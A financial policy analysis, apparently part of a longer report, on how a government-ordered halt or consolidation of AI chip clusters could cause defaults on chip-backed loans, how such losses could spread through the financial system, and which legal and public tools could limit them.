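The reaction to the November rule suggests that many lenders would wait for a government to act before changing their prices or terms. The rule surprised many dealmakers, according to The Business Times, even though the United States had been tightening its chip controls since 2022. Citigroup and JPMorgan apparently acted sooner, but they had already lent to a company that did business with Megaspeed. No lender has had a similar experience with a halt.

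## Could forced consolidation set off a wider credit crisis?

Losses on chip-backed loans alone probably couldn't cause a wider credit crisis. Companies have disclosed at most about $62 billion of these loans, or about 0.2 percent of US GDP. Forced consolidation would be more dangerous if it also lowered the value of AI companies' shares and their other debt, which is about 20 times as large as the chip-backed loans. The danger would also grow if a halt came several years from now, after companies had borrowed much more.

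No government has ordered a consolidation, so nobody has seen how such losses would spread. Some of the possible routes were visible by 2026, in milder forms and with other causes.

| Route | What has happened so far |
|---|---|
| A default on one debt triggers defaults on a borrower's other debts | No reported case at a large neocloud |
| A data center landlord loses its main tenant | DayOne is ending one tenant's contracts, with no reported default on its own debt |
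| Lenders call many guarantees at once | No reported case involving AI chips |
| Lenders stop making new loans | Seen in Southeast Asia in November 2026 |
| Investors withdraw from private credit funds | Seen since early 2026, mainly over loan quality and software companies |
| Banks cut their credit lines to those funds | No reported case; banks were still lending in May 2026 |
| Forced sales push down prices | Seen with bitcoin-mining machines in 2021, but not with AI chips |

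### One borrower, its parent and its landlord

CoreWeave's loan terms limit how far a default can spread. The cross-default clause in DDTL 5.0 leaves out most of the group's other borrowing, so a missed payment on DDTL 3.0 wouldn't automatically put DDTL 5.0 in default.

Losses are more likely to spread through the parent company's guarantees. CoreWeave guaranteed both of those loans, which total up to $5.7 billion. If an order stopped the rent on both when they were fully drawn, and the chips sold for half the debt, the lenders could claim $2.85 billion from CoreWeave. CoreWeave also owes $4 billion on the two issues of unsecured notes that fell in October. The noteholders and the chip lenders would then have to share whatever CoreWeave had left.

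A neocloud that can't pay its lenders may also stop paying its landlord, and the landlord often has debts of its own. Some data center bonds depend on a single tenant. In 2025 investors bought bonds to finance Hyperion, a $27 billion data center in Louisiana for Meta. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80 percent of the joint venture behind it, and the bonds were rated A+ and yielded 6.58 percent, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Bonds that depend on a neocloud pay more. In November 2025 the developer Applied Digital sold $2.35 billion of notes at 9.25 percent to build data centers in North Dakota that CoreWeave had leased.

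Suppose the chips in the example loan sit in a building that the landlord financed with $500 million borrowed at 7 percent. The neocloud's yearly running costs are $120 million, including $60 million in rent. The landlord owes $35 million a year in interest, which the rent covers comfortably. The landlord also gets paid before the chip lender, because loans like CoreWeave's put data center rent ahead of interest. Customers could cut their payments to the neocloud from $400 million to $120 million, and it could still cover its running costs. A training ban could therefore cause the chip lender a loss without harming the landlord.

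A power-off order would hurt them both. The landlord would lose its only rent and might struggle to find another tenant. The idle chips would still fill the building, and under the 2025 draft agreement inspectors would have to approve their removal. Most companies that might want the space would also have idle chips.

The landlord's debt would probably also last longer than the chip lender's. Most of the debt raised for AI has paid for data center buildings and facilities, and this debt tends to run for more than ten years, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

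### Guarantees called together

A chip maker that guarantees many loans expects only a few of the borrowers to default in any year. Suppose it has promised 20 borrowers like the one in the example that each borrower's chips will sell for at least $300 million at the end of year three. In an ordinary year, one borrower defaults, its chips sell for $180 million, and the chip maker pays $120 million. If a government permanently switches off all 20 clusters and nobody will buy the chips, the chip maker owes $6 billion, or 50 times as much.

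Big technology companies have guaranteed roughly $120 billion of other companies' obligations. The BIS listed guarantees among the ways AI financing could transmit a shock, but didn't estimate the losses.

Companies sometimes rescue their off-balance-sheet vehicles to protect their own credit. In December 2007, Citigroup said it would move $49 billion of assets from its investment vehicles onto its own balance sheet to prevent ratings downgrades and forced sales. Lichtenberg compares this with the ECB's worry about AI. If earnings disappoint, the ECB expects the debt behind the AI buildout to appear gradually on technology companies' balance sheets, which would weaken their credit ratings.

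A halt could instead leave a landlord's lenders with a loss that they had expected the technology company renting the data center to cover. Under US accounting rules, a company records a lease only when the asset goes into use. If a government banned a new data center's intended use before it opened, the technology company might argue that its lease had never started.

### Funds, banks and forced sales

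Chip-backed loans, which borrowers repay in instalments, are less vulnerable to a refinancing freeze than notes that fall due all at once. The hyperscalers are becoming more exposed to a freeze. Their free cash flow (the cash left after investment) is shrinking, and the Bank of England thinks this makes their investment plans more dependent on refinancing.

Private credit funds have faced withdrawals since the start of 2026. *Stress in global private credit markets* (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, 2026), a feature in the ECB's May stability review, lists loan quality and software companies that AI might displace among the worries. Some funds paid every investor who asked, while others limited withdrawals under caps in their contracts. The US Federal Reserve judged in May that further withdrawals posed a limited risk to financial stability, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Funds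 were still capping withdrawals in November, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's latest report.

Suppose investors ask for 12 percent of a $2 billion fund in one quarter, and the fund caps withdrawals at 5 percent. It pays out $100 million and makes investors wait for the other $140 million. The cap spares the fund from selling loans in a hurry, but investors who expect a queue have a reason to ask for their money early.

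Most private credit funds don't have this problem because, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, they generally lock in investors' money for the life of their loans, about four to eight years. A halt might help some of these funds a little. Private credit funds have lent heavily to software companies, and investors fear that better AI will take those companies' customers. If AI stopped improving, some of those loans would become safer, which could offset part of the losses on AI infrastructure.

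Banks and private credit funds can pass financial trouble to each other. A bank worried about AI could refuse to renew a fund's credit line, which might force the fund to sell assets. A fund facing losses could fail to repay its bank. Eurofi (2026), a European forum on financial policy, published an estimate that euro area banks' exposures to all kinds of non-bank financial firms equal about 10 percent of bank assets. These firms also supply about 15 percent of banks' funding, which banks could lose if the firms needed their cash back.

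The exposure to private credit is much smaller. Cera and colleagues put it at €62.5 billion for euro area banks, or 0.2 percent of their assets. Losing all of it would reduce the banks' equity by 2.5 percent.

Forced sales could spread losses to people who own no AI debt. A fund that can't raise much money from its claim on switched-off chips might sell corporate bonds or other loans instead. If many funds did this in the same week, prices could fall for borrowers that have nothing to do with AI. Leveraged investors, who have borrowed to buy assets, might then have to sell too. The Fed found that hedge fund leverage was at its highest since the Fed's records began in 2013.

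### What the official scenarios assume

Central banks have studied what would happen if AI companies' earnings disappointed investors, or if private credit suffered heavy defaults. None of the scenarios described here includes a legal order to stop using chips.

The most detailed numbers come from Cera and colleagues, who modeled a shock in three stages:

1. Private credit borrowers default. Among ordinary borrowers, 10 percent default and lenders lose half of what those borrowers owe. Among software companies, 30 percent default and lenders lose 80 percent.
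2. Software companies with other risky loans and bonds default at the same rates.
3. Investors panic. Share prices fall 30 percent, high-yield bonds lose 25 percent of their value, and investors pull money out of bond funds and private credit funds.

Cera and colleagues modeled defaults across private credit, with the worst in software. In their scenario, euro area banks lose at most 1.3 percent of their equity, partly because their loans to private credit funds are mostly senior. Pension funds lose 5 to 6 percent of their total assets, according to Asia Business Daily's *ECB*, and insurers about 4 percent, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). *Off the Books* misdescribes the trigger as disappointing AI revenue.

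Most of the losses come from the panic in the third stage. Private credit makes up about 1.4 percent of pension funds' assets, so even losing all of it would account for far less than the 5 to 6 percent they lose in the scenario. The rest comes mainly from falling share prices. Cera and colleagues think pension funds and insurers could generally withstand such losses, because they invest for the long term and savers can't demand all their money back at once.

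In November 2026, the ECB again examined AI debt and estimated that eight companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments by mid-year. The Fed's estimate was more than $3 trillion, but the ECB used a different method and added Anthropic to the Fed's seven companies. The ECB also pointed to similarities with the period before 2008, including loans that outlast the equipment they paid for and revenue that depends on companies financing their own customers. Its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote in the foreword to the ECB's review that banks had no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, but could suffer through their links with non-banks.

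In July the Bank of England published a scenario in which investors lower their expectations for AI's productivity and profits. US shares fall 45 percent over six quarters, the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments rises by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar stays weaker. UK GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. About half of the fall comes from higher corporate borrowing costs and 36 percent from lower share prices.

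British banks had passed earlier Bank of England stress tests that included economic damage at least this severe. But in the AI scenario, the markets for US and British government bonds kept working well, and the Bank warned that the consequences could have been more serious if those markets had come under pressure. It also noted that the modest amount of AI debt had limited the danger so far, but that this debt was growing quickly. AI-related companies issued 41 percent of US high-yield bonds in 2026 up to the time of the report, excluding refinancing. At the end of 2025, they made up only 1 percent of a leading index of existing high-yield bonds.

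Aldasoro and colleagues, writing for BIS in January, called the risks to the economy and financial stability "moderate." They compared AI with earlier investment booms in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. In the year after those booms ended, GDP growth averaged more than 1 percentage point lower than during the boom. They warned that a large fall in share prices could make the end of the AI boom more damaging than these averages. They also expected private credit to AI companies to grow from just over $200 billion to between $300 billion and $600 billion by 2030.

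The Fed, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have raised concerns, but their work is less useful for estimating losses from AI debt. The FSB's figures measure banks' exposure to private credit, and the IMF warned in April about circular financing, according to Shaping Tomorrow. In November, the Fed described the US banking system as sound and resilient. Its annual stress test covers large banks' exposures.

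A Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey found that 87 percent of 23 market contacts considered AI a leading potential shock to financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months, up from 50 percent of 20 contacts in the spring. EconoTimes reports that they worried about uncertain returns on investment and a fall in AI shares.

### What a legal order would change

Lending to many borrowers would not protect a fund if a permanent power-off order made them all default together. Suppose a fund holds 20 loans like the one in the example, all two years old, and each has a 5 percent chance of defaulting in a year. The fund should expect one default that year, and if the defaults are independent, the chance of five or more is only about one in 400. But a permanent power-off order could cause all 20 borrowers, who would owe $10.3 billion in total, to default in the same month.

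In an ordinary downturn, some borrowers would survive because they had better customers or cheaper electricity. A power-off order would stop income at their data centers too. Lenders to Meta's suppliers would be safer than others only if Meta's contracts required it to keep paying during the shutdown.

When a neocloud fails, a hyperscaler or a stronger neocloud might normally buy its chips or take over its lease, perhaps at a low price. After a worldwide power-off order, these companies would have idle chips of their own and no use for more. Private credit funds have uninvested money, but even a low price wouldn't tempt them to buy chips that may never run again. They might buy a lender's claim for compensation from the government if they thought it would succeed.

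Lenders can anticipate forced consolidation. Banks in Southeast Asia froze work on a loan the day before the November 2026 chip rule took effect. Governments would probably negotiate a treaty for months, giving lenders much more time to pull out.

New lending could stop even if most lenders thought a consolidation order was unlikely. Suppose a lender believes there is a 10 percent chance of an order in the next year, and that an order would cost it half of what it lends. Its expected loss is 5 percent of the loan, which is more than the 4.5 percentage point interest margin on DDTL 5.0, so a new loan on those terms would no longer be worth making. A neocloud that had already ordered chips might then fail for lack of money, even if the treaty talks later collapsed.

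Advance warning would also shrink the amount lenders had at stake, as long as existing customers kept paying. If all $62 billion of chip-backed loans were new and followed the example loan's repayment schedule, two years without new lending would reduce the total to about $40 billion. A long negotiation might therefore hurt lenders less than a surprise would, but hurt neoclouds and chip makers more.

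### What would limit the damage

The 2025 draft proposes monitoring most large data centers in place, which would cause few defaults. Investors could still panic if they didn't understand the rules, but they should calm down as rents continued to arrive.

Compensation would greatly reduce lenders' losses, even under a harsh version of consolidation. If governments bought the chips at market value and every lender lost 5 to 30 percent, as in the example loan, losses on all $62 billion of chip-backed loans would total $3 billion to $19 billion. But lenders might wait years for the money, and banks and funds would need to keep paying their own creditors in the meantime.

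If a government paid for the chips, many others would still lose money. Landlords would have empty buildings, and Nvidia's shareholders would lose the profits they had expected from future sales. The government could therefore treat chip lenders generously and still cause a stock market crash.

Banks are well placed to absorb losses on the loans. According to 樊, US banks' capital is close to a record high. A 5 percent loss on the largest banks' nearly $1 trillion of exposure to AI finance would be about $50 billion. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements after about $550 billion of hypothetical losses. But if a halt also caused a recession, banks would lose money on ordinary loans too.

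### Adding up the losses

AI debt totals roughly $1.3 trillion, including the $62 billion secured on chips. This combines the Fed's estimate of $1.1 trillion in public debt with about $200 billion of private credit. The total is approximate because the estimates use different definitions and may omit some private loans.

The first two rows of the table borrow loss rates from Cera and colleagues. Their ordinary private credit borrowers cause a loss of

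10% × 50% = 5%

of the money lent. For software companies, the corresponding figure is 30% × 80% = 24%.

| Case | Loss on chip-secured debt ($bn) | Loss on all AI debt ($bn) | All AI losses as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent loss on everything | 3 | 65 | 0.2% |
| 24 percent loss on everything | 15 | 312 | 1.0% |
| Permanent switch-off without compensation | 62 | 447 | 1.5% |

In the last row, lenders lose all $62 billion secured on chips. They lose only 5 percent of the hyperscalers' $520 billion of bonds, because those companies have other income. They lose half of the remaining $718 billion, which includes data center debt and private credit. The total is

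62 + 26 + 359 = $447 billion.

The 50 percent loss rate is a guess, and the total depends heavily on it. If lenders lost only a quarter of the remaining debt, the total would fall to about $268 billion. Some of that debt may be owed by profitable companies that could repay it without any AI income. But the table leaves out lost rent and other unpaid commitments that don't count as debt.

The table also leaves out shareholders' losses, which could be much larger. The Bank of England estimates that AI companies make up around half the value of the S&P 500 index. If their shares lost 60 percent and no other company's shares moved, the index would fall 30 percent. That would match the share-price fall in the ECB's third stage, which caused most of the pension funds' losses. AI shares would have to lose 90 percent to produce the Bank of England's 45 percent fall on their own.

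A strict training ban might plausibly cause a 60 percent fall in share prices, because today's prices depend on many years of rapid growth. But the hyperscalers would keep their advertising, software and ordinary cloud businesses, and under the draft they could still sell access to existing models. If a halt did cause a financial crisis, it would probably spread mostly through shares and the debt investors had taken on to buy them, and chip-backed loans would add fairly little.

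### Telecoms and subprime

Telecoms companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to build fiber-optic networks, and many failed when demand grew more slowly than they expected. The largest, WorldCom, went bankrupt in July 2002 with about $41 billion of debt, roughly 0.4 percent of US GDP. Its collapse shocked the bond market but didn't bring down any major bank. All the chip-backed loans known today add up to about half as much as WorldCom's debt, relative to the size of the economy.

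WorldCom's creditors were much better placed than lenders with switched-off chips would be, because the network kept running through the bankruptcy. Most bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar in new bonds and shares. Unused fiber, unlike AI chips, could also sit in the ground for years until someone needed it.

Aldasoro and colleagues found that the economic slowdown after the dot-com boom was the largest of those they studied, although the boom had been small relative to GDP. They put AI investment at about half the size of the dot-com boom, using data up to mid-2025. AI spending has grown quickly since then, and the Fed thinks its pace may soon exceed that of the 1990s telecoms boom, according to 樊.

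Subprime mortgages, which went to US home buyers with poor credit, were much larger relative to the economy than AI debt is. Cera and colleagues put them at $1.5 trillion in 2006, or 10.9 percent of US GDP. AI debt is similar in dollars, at $1.3 trillion, but only about 4.4 percent of GDP because the economy has grown. In April 2008 the International Monetary Fund expected losses of about $565 billion on US home loans and the securities behind them, or roughly 4 percent of GDP, compared with 1.5 percent in the harshest case in the table.

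Subprime losses were so destructive partly because banks and their off-balance-sheet vehicles had bought mortgage securities with short-term loans. When lenders refused to renew those loans, the banks and vehicles had to sell the securities at almost any price. Most private credit funds, by contrast, borrow relatively little and get their money from long-term investors. Euro area banks also have much less exposure to private credit than they had to subprime, and their loans to the funds are mostly senior.

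The resemblance to subprime could become stronger if chip-backed borrowing keeps growing. JPMorgan estimates that AI chips may need more than $2 trillion of funding over the next five years, according to the Bank of England. Suppose neoclouds and others borrow 70 percent of that against the chips, in equal amounts of $280 billion a year, and repay each loan on the example's schedule. Just after the fifth round of borrowing, they would owe

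280 × (1 + 0.83 + 0.65 + 0.45 + 0.23) ≈ $880 billion.

That is 14 times the present total, and a permanent switch-off without compensation could wipe out all of it. The real figure should be lower, because hyperscalers will buy many of the chips with their own cash or unsecured bonds. But even a third of the full amount, about $290 billion, would be nearly five times what chip lenders could lose today.

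## How could a consolidation rule limit defaults?

A government could prevent most defaults by letting pledged chips keep earning rent. If it had to move them, a six-month pause on loan payments would probably keep the borrower in the example loan from defaulting during the move. But if it switched the chips off permanently, no help for creditors would restore the income, and the government could only decide how much of the $516 million loss to cover.

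The 2025 draft agreement would leave most large clusters in place and suggests paying some owners, but it has no provisions for lenders. Those would have to come from an amended treaty or from national laws.

### Leaving chips where they are

If inspectors shut the example cluster for a week to install equipment, the lost rent could breach the loan's coverage covenant. Scher and colleagues suggest that AI companies could install security measures before the agreement takes effect, so that inspectors would only need to check them. A borrower could then do the work during ordinary maintenance. The government could also pay for the monitoring, so that its cost didn't push coverage below the minimum.

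Permission to stay might not last, which weakens this safeguard. Chips would have to leave any facility that inspectors couldn't secure. The Technical Body could ask a state to gather its chips into fewer places, and some large clusters might eventually have to move away from cities. A lender with three years left on its loan therefore couldn't rely on the inspectors' initial decision.

A rule that favored financed chips would also invite abuse, because the owner of a small cluster could pledge it for a token loan to avoid moving it. To prevent this, the government could protect only liens that lenders had recorded before it announced the rule.

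### Liens that move with the chips

A lien usually survives a move within one country but may not survive a move abroad. The agreement could require every member state to recognize liens that were valid where the chips came from. Aviation has a similar system. Under the Cape Town Convention of 2001, lenders record their claims on aircraft in an international registry, and the earliest registered claim generally has priority in every member country.

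The draft's chip register, which states would update at least every 90 days, has no field for liens. A separate lien register could use the same serial numbers, which CoreWeave's SPV already gives its lenders. Officials could then warn a lender when someone asked to move or destroy its collateral, and they would know whom to pay if the government bought the chips. They could also check how much debt depended on a cluster before switching it off.

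To set up the lien register, many US lenders would have to file again by serial number, because they normally record a lien under the borrower's name, often with a description as broad as "all assets." States might want to keep the chips' locations secret, in which case a national office could match the two registers without showing lenders where the chips were.

Recording a lien protects a lender's priority among creditors but doesn't produce any rent. That priority is worth little if nobody may use the chips.

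### A pause on acceleration

Under CoreWeave's loan terms, an SPV could default around day 90, a month before the draft's deadline for gathering chips. A law could prevent this by temporarily barring lenders from using an official order to move the chips as grounds for accelerating a loan or seizing its collateral. It would also have to suspend the 90-day limit for replacing a customer contract.

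The borrower would still owe its monthly payments. By the end of a six-month move, it would have used up its cash reserve and still be $76 million behind, and it would need about a year to catch up from its spare income. If the ban ended on the day the chips restarted, the lender could demand the whole debt the next day.

It would be better to postpone the payments too and extend the loan by six months. Interest would raise the debt from $516 million to about $537 million. The borrower would then owe about $208 million a year and would not miss a payment, though its coverage would be 1.34, just below CoreWeave's minimum of 1.35.

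The lender would take on more risk while it waited. If the borrower still failed at the end of the pause, the chips would be worth $410 million or $279 million, depending on whether they lost 30 or 40 percent of their value a year. The lender would lose $127 million or $258 million, about $100 million more than if it had sold the chips immediately. A private credit fund might also have to keep paying its own bank while it received nothing from the neocloud.

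A pause on debt payments wouldn't cover the borrower's operating costs, such as wages and rent. If those costs continued at $120 million a year, the borrower would need $60 million during the move and have only $24 million in reserve. A government grant of $36 million would make up the difference.

US governments paused creditors' rights during the Depression. A 1933 Minnesota law let courts give homeowners up to about two more years to save a foreclosed home if they paid a reasonable rent. The Supreme Court upheld the law 5–4 in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934). The Court struck down Congress's five-year pause for farmers in *Radford*, but in 1937 it upheld a replacement with a three-year pause. Chips lose value much faster than farms, so a pause of a few months would be easier to defend in court than one of several years.

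### Paying the lienholder

A government that buys pledged chips could pay the lender directly. The lender would be paid sooner, so less interest would build up, and the SPV couldn't deduct taxes and costs first. But paying directly wouldn't raise the price, so if the government paid market value, the lender would still be $26 million to $156 million short.

The government could instead promise to pay off the whole debt, even when it exceeded the chips' value. This would favor the lenders who had taken the most risk. If the example lender had advanced 90 percent of the chips' cost instead of 80 percent, the government would pay $91 million to $221 million above market value. If the lender had advanced only half the cost, the chips would cover the debt and the government would pay nothing extra.

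The closest precedent for compensating an industry after a government idled its equipment is from September 2001, when the United States grounded civilian aircraft after the terrorist attacks. Within two weeks, Congress had provided $5 billion for airlines, according to Blair's *The Economics of Post-September 11 Financial Aid to Airlines*. The money covered airlines' losses from the first four days of the grounding and losses they expected through the end of the year because fewer people were flying.

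In *State of the U.S. Commercial Airline Industry* (2001), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, recalled advising lawmakers to distinguish the effects of the airspace closure from those of the economic downturn. A consolidation law would need to make a similar distinction. Suppose a sell-off in AI had already cut the example borrower's income from $280 million a year to $200 million. A six-month shutdown would then cost it $100 million. The government could reasonably pay that $100 million and leave the loss from the sell-off to the borrower and its lenders.

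### Guaranteeing or buying the loans

The 2001 law also authorized up to $10 billion in federal loans and guarantees. The guarantees left lenders with some of the risk. For example, the government guaranteed $40.5 million, or 90 percent, of a $45 million loan that Aloha Airlines repaid, according to the U.S. Treasury's *recent activity* page.

The government also asked for a share of any recovery. It guaranteed $390 million of a loan to America West and in return received options on up to a third of the company. Most big airlines stayed out because they didn't want the government as a part owner, according to NBC News' *U.S. sees profit on airline loan program*. The program's board rejected more than half of the applicants and approved $1.6 billion in guarantees for six airlines.

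A guarantee can also come too late. US Airways had conditional approval for a $900 million guarantee but filed for bankruptcy about a month later, because it couldn't win concessions from its creditors, suppliers and unions quickly enough. A neocloud receiving no rent would have even less time, because its cash reserve would last about six weeks.

During the pandemic, the US Federal Reserve bought 95 percent of each loan in its Main Street program for small and midsize companies. The original lender kept the other 5 percent. By January 2026, borrowers had fully repaid 70 percent of the 1,830 loans, according to GAO's *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* (2026). About 17 percent had caused losses. The Fed sold some of these loss-making loans back to the original lenders for about 50 cents per dollar owed.

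The remaining 14 percent were still outstanding. The Fed gave some borrowers more time, but about 70 percent of those whose loans lasted to the final due date couldn't make the last large payment on time. More time helps a borrower whose income is coming back, as it would after a move, but it would do little for a neocloud with permanently idle chips.

Airlines received a different kind of help in 2020. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Treasury’s Assistance to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses* (2026), the Treasury distributed $59 billion to cover payrolls, and large recipients had to promise to repay part of it. It also offered $46 billion in loans to airlines and national security businesses, but they borrowed less than $3 billion because the terms were strict and the payroll money was more attractive. One borrower, the trucking company Yellow, later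 went bankrupt but still repaid its loan by selling its assets. A neocloud with switched-off chips might not be able to do the same.

| Program | Authorized | Used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline loans and guarantees, 2001 | $10 billion | $1.6 billion | Officials expected a profit |
| Fed lending against asset-backed securities, 2009 | $200 billion at first, later up to $1 trillion | $71 billion | No losses |
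| Fed facilities with Treasury backing, 2020 | $1.95 trillion | About $41 billion | Losses on some Main Street loans |
| Airline payroll support, 2020–21 | $63 billion | $59 billion | Mostly grants; more than half of the $15 billion in repayable notes outstanding in April 2026 |
| Loans to airlines and national security businesses, 2020 | $46 billion | Under $3 billion | Estimated cost under $10 million |

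In all four credit programs, governments lent far less than they had authorized, partly because a promise of support can be enough to bring private lenders back. In 2020, large companies were selling bonds again within weeks of the Fed's announcement, before the Fed had bought any. But investors in 2020 expected most companies to reopen. They would have less reason to expect this during a halt that might last decades.

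### Central bank lending

The Fed's 2009 Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility (TALF) is the nearest model for central bank lending against chip-backed debt. In late 2008, investors had stopped buying bonds backed by car loans, student loans and similar debts, so the Fed lent money to investors who would buy them. Some of the eligible bonds were backed by equipment loans, according to the Federal Reserve's page on TALF.

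The Fed accepted only bonds with the top rating, AAA, and lent less than their market value. An investor could give up the bond instead of repaying, but would then lose the money it had put in. The Treasury would take up to $20 billion of any further losses, and the Fed would take the rest. None of this protection was needed, and the program paid out $745.7 million to the Treasury and the New York Fed, according to the New York Fed's *Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility (2009)*.

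Ashcraft, Malz and Pozsar (2012), in *The Federal Reserve's Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility*, judged that the facility succeeded where the problem was a lack of liquidity. Many of the bonds were sound, but buyers couldn't borrow the money to hold them. Chip-backed debt could face the same problem if investors panicked about a rule that left the chips running, but a power-off order would make the loans themselves unsound.

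Few chip-backed loans would qualify under the 2009 rules anyway. CoreWeave's DDTL 4.0, its highest-rated loan, is rated in the single-A range, and DDTL 5.0 is below investment grade. Both are loans rather than bonds. In 2008 the Fed decided against lending directly to finance companies, partly because it would have had to judge both the companies, which it knew little about, and the loans they had made. Senior chip-backed bonds might qualify if they had AAA ratings, but a rating agency would probably downgrade them once a shutdown seemed likely.

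### The tools applied to the example loan

The table compares four tools at the end of year two, when the borrower owes $516 million. It assumes that operating costs stop during a six-month move and that permanently switched-off chips are worthless.

| Tool | Does the borrower miss payments during a six-month move? | Lender's loss after a permanent switch-off ($m) | Public's loss after a permanent switch-off ($m) |
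|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, unless its parent pays | 516 | 0 |
| Six-month pause on payments and acceleration | No | 516 | 0 |
| Government guarantee of 90% of the lender's loss | Yes, unless its parent pays | 52 | 464 |
| Central bank lends the lender 85% of the debt, without recourse | Yes, unless its parent pays | 77 | 439 |
| Government buys the loan at 70 cents on the dollar | Yes, but the government can choose to wait | 155 | 361 |

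Only the pause prevents missed payments during the move, and it costs the public nothing. The total loss after a permanent switch-off is $516 million whichever tool the government uses. A guarantee could still help during a move by making the lender more patient. The government could also have the guarantee cover each payment as it fell due. This would prevent a missed payment to the lender but would require public money at once.

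### Would stages calm lenders?

The draft's appendix would bring chips under monitoring in stages. Inspectors would start with clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day. They would reach those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and would finish with the smallest covered clusters within two years.

Starting with the largest clusters should suit most chip lenders. The 32,000 chips behind the example loan would be monitored from the first day, and the lender would soon see that the rent was still being paid. The appendix leaves unclear whether clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 chips, which would have cost roughly $31 million to $310 million at 2025 prices, would stay or move, so their lenders might assume they would move.

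Lenders could do little in ten days about money they had already lent, except try to sell the loans at a discount. They would have far more time before the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues describe one possible path that starts with a joint declaration by the United States and China, moves to exchanges of information, and gets to negotiations on chip consolidation only in its third stage. Judging by how quickly banks reacted to the November 2026 chip rule, many would probably stop lending well before the third stage ended.

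A government could reduce this risk by publishing the terms for lenders early. A lender might see a 10 percent chance of an order and expect one to cost it half its money. Its expected loss would be 5 percent of the loan, so it wouldn't find a new loan on DDTL 5.0's terms worth making. If the government convincingly promises to leave the chips running, the lender might expect an order to cost it only a tenth of its money. Its expected loss would then fall to 1 percent, and the loan could be worth making again.

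That promise would be hard to make convincing because, in an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could change the size of the clusters that the agreement covers, or the limits on training, for 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a staged timetable could give states more chances to hide chips, so governments couldn't slow the process down much for the sake of lenders.

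### Should the public protect lenders?

Lenders charged extra interest for the risk that they might not be repaid. If the example loan paid the same margin as DDTL 5.0, that extra interest would total about $66 million by the end of year two. This is more than the $26 million lenders would lose if chip prices fell 30 percent a year and the government bought the chips at market value, but much less than the $156 million they would lose if prices fell 40 percent a year.

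Opposition to an AI bailout comes from several political directions. In a conservative opinion column, *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz (2026) warned that Washington was drifting back to the "too big to fail" approach of 2008. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report from the antimonopoly Open Markets Institute, urged policymakers to prepare to resist demands for a rescue. Both were writing about a collapse of the AI boom, not a halt required by law.

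The concern is moral hazard, which means people take more risk when they expect someone else to cover the losses. The Congressional Budget Office says investors who expect a rescue may accept lower interest for the same risk, watch borrowers less closely and lend to weaker companies. It suggests governments can reduce the problem by taking warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. If the company recovers, the public gains and the existing shareholders pay something for the help.

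The moral hazard argument is weaker when the government causes the loss. A chip lender can check a customer's finances and refuse to lend too much, but it can't prevent a treaty. If officials switch off a financially sound borrower's chips for everyone's safety, it seems unfair to make that borrower's lenders bear most of the loss. But a promise of full repayment could still lead lenders to lend more while the treaty was being negotiated, which would make a halt more expensive and give governments a reason to back away from it.

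Some of the losses would also reach ordinary savers. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, notes that many private equity firms with private credit businesses also own life insurers. When a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders, up to certain limits. Other insurers finance these funds, and many states let them recover part of the cost through lower taxes. Dayen sees this as an existing bailout. A government could therefore protect policyholders without rescuing every fund that had lent against chips, but savers who had invested directly in those funds would still lose money.

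A cutoff date would reduce the moral hazard. The government could promise market-value compensation for chips securing loans signed before it announced the rule, and no compensation for chips securing later loans. But new lending might then stop on the day of the announcement, which would hurt neoclouds that had already ordered chips. The government could extend the promise to loans for equipment under contract by that date, but that would also protect some lenders who knew about the rule when they signed.
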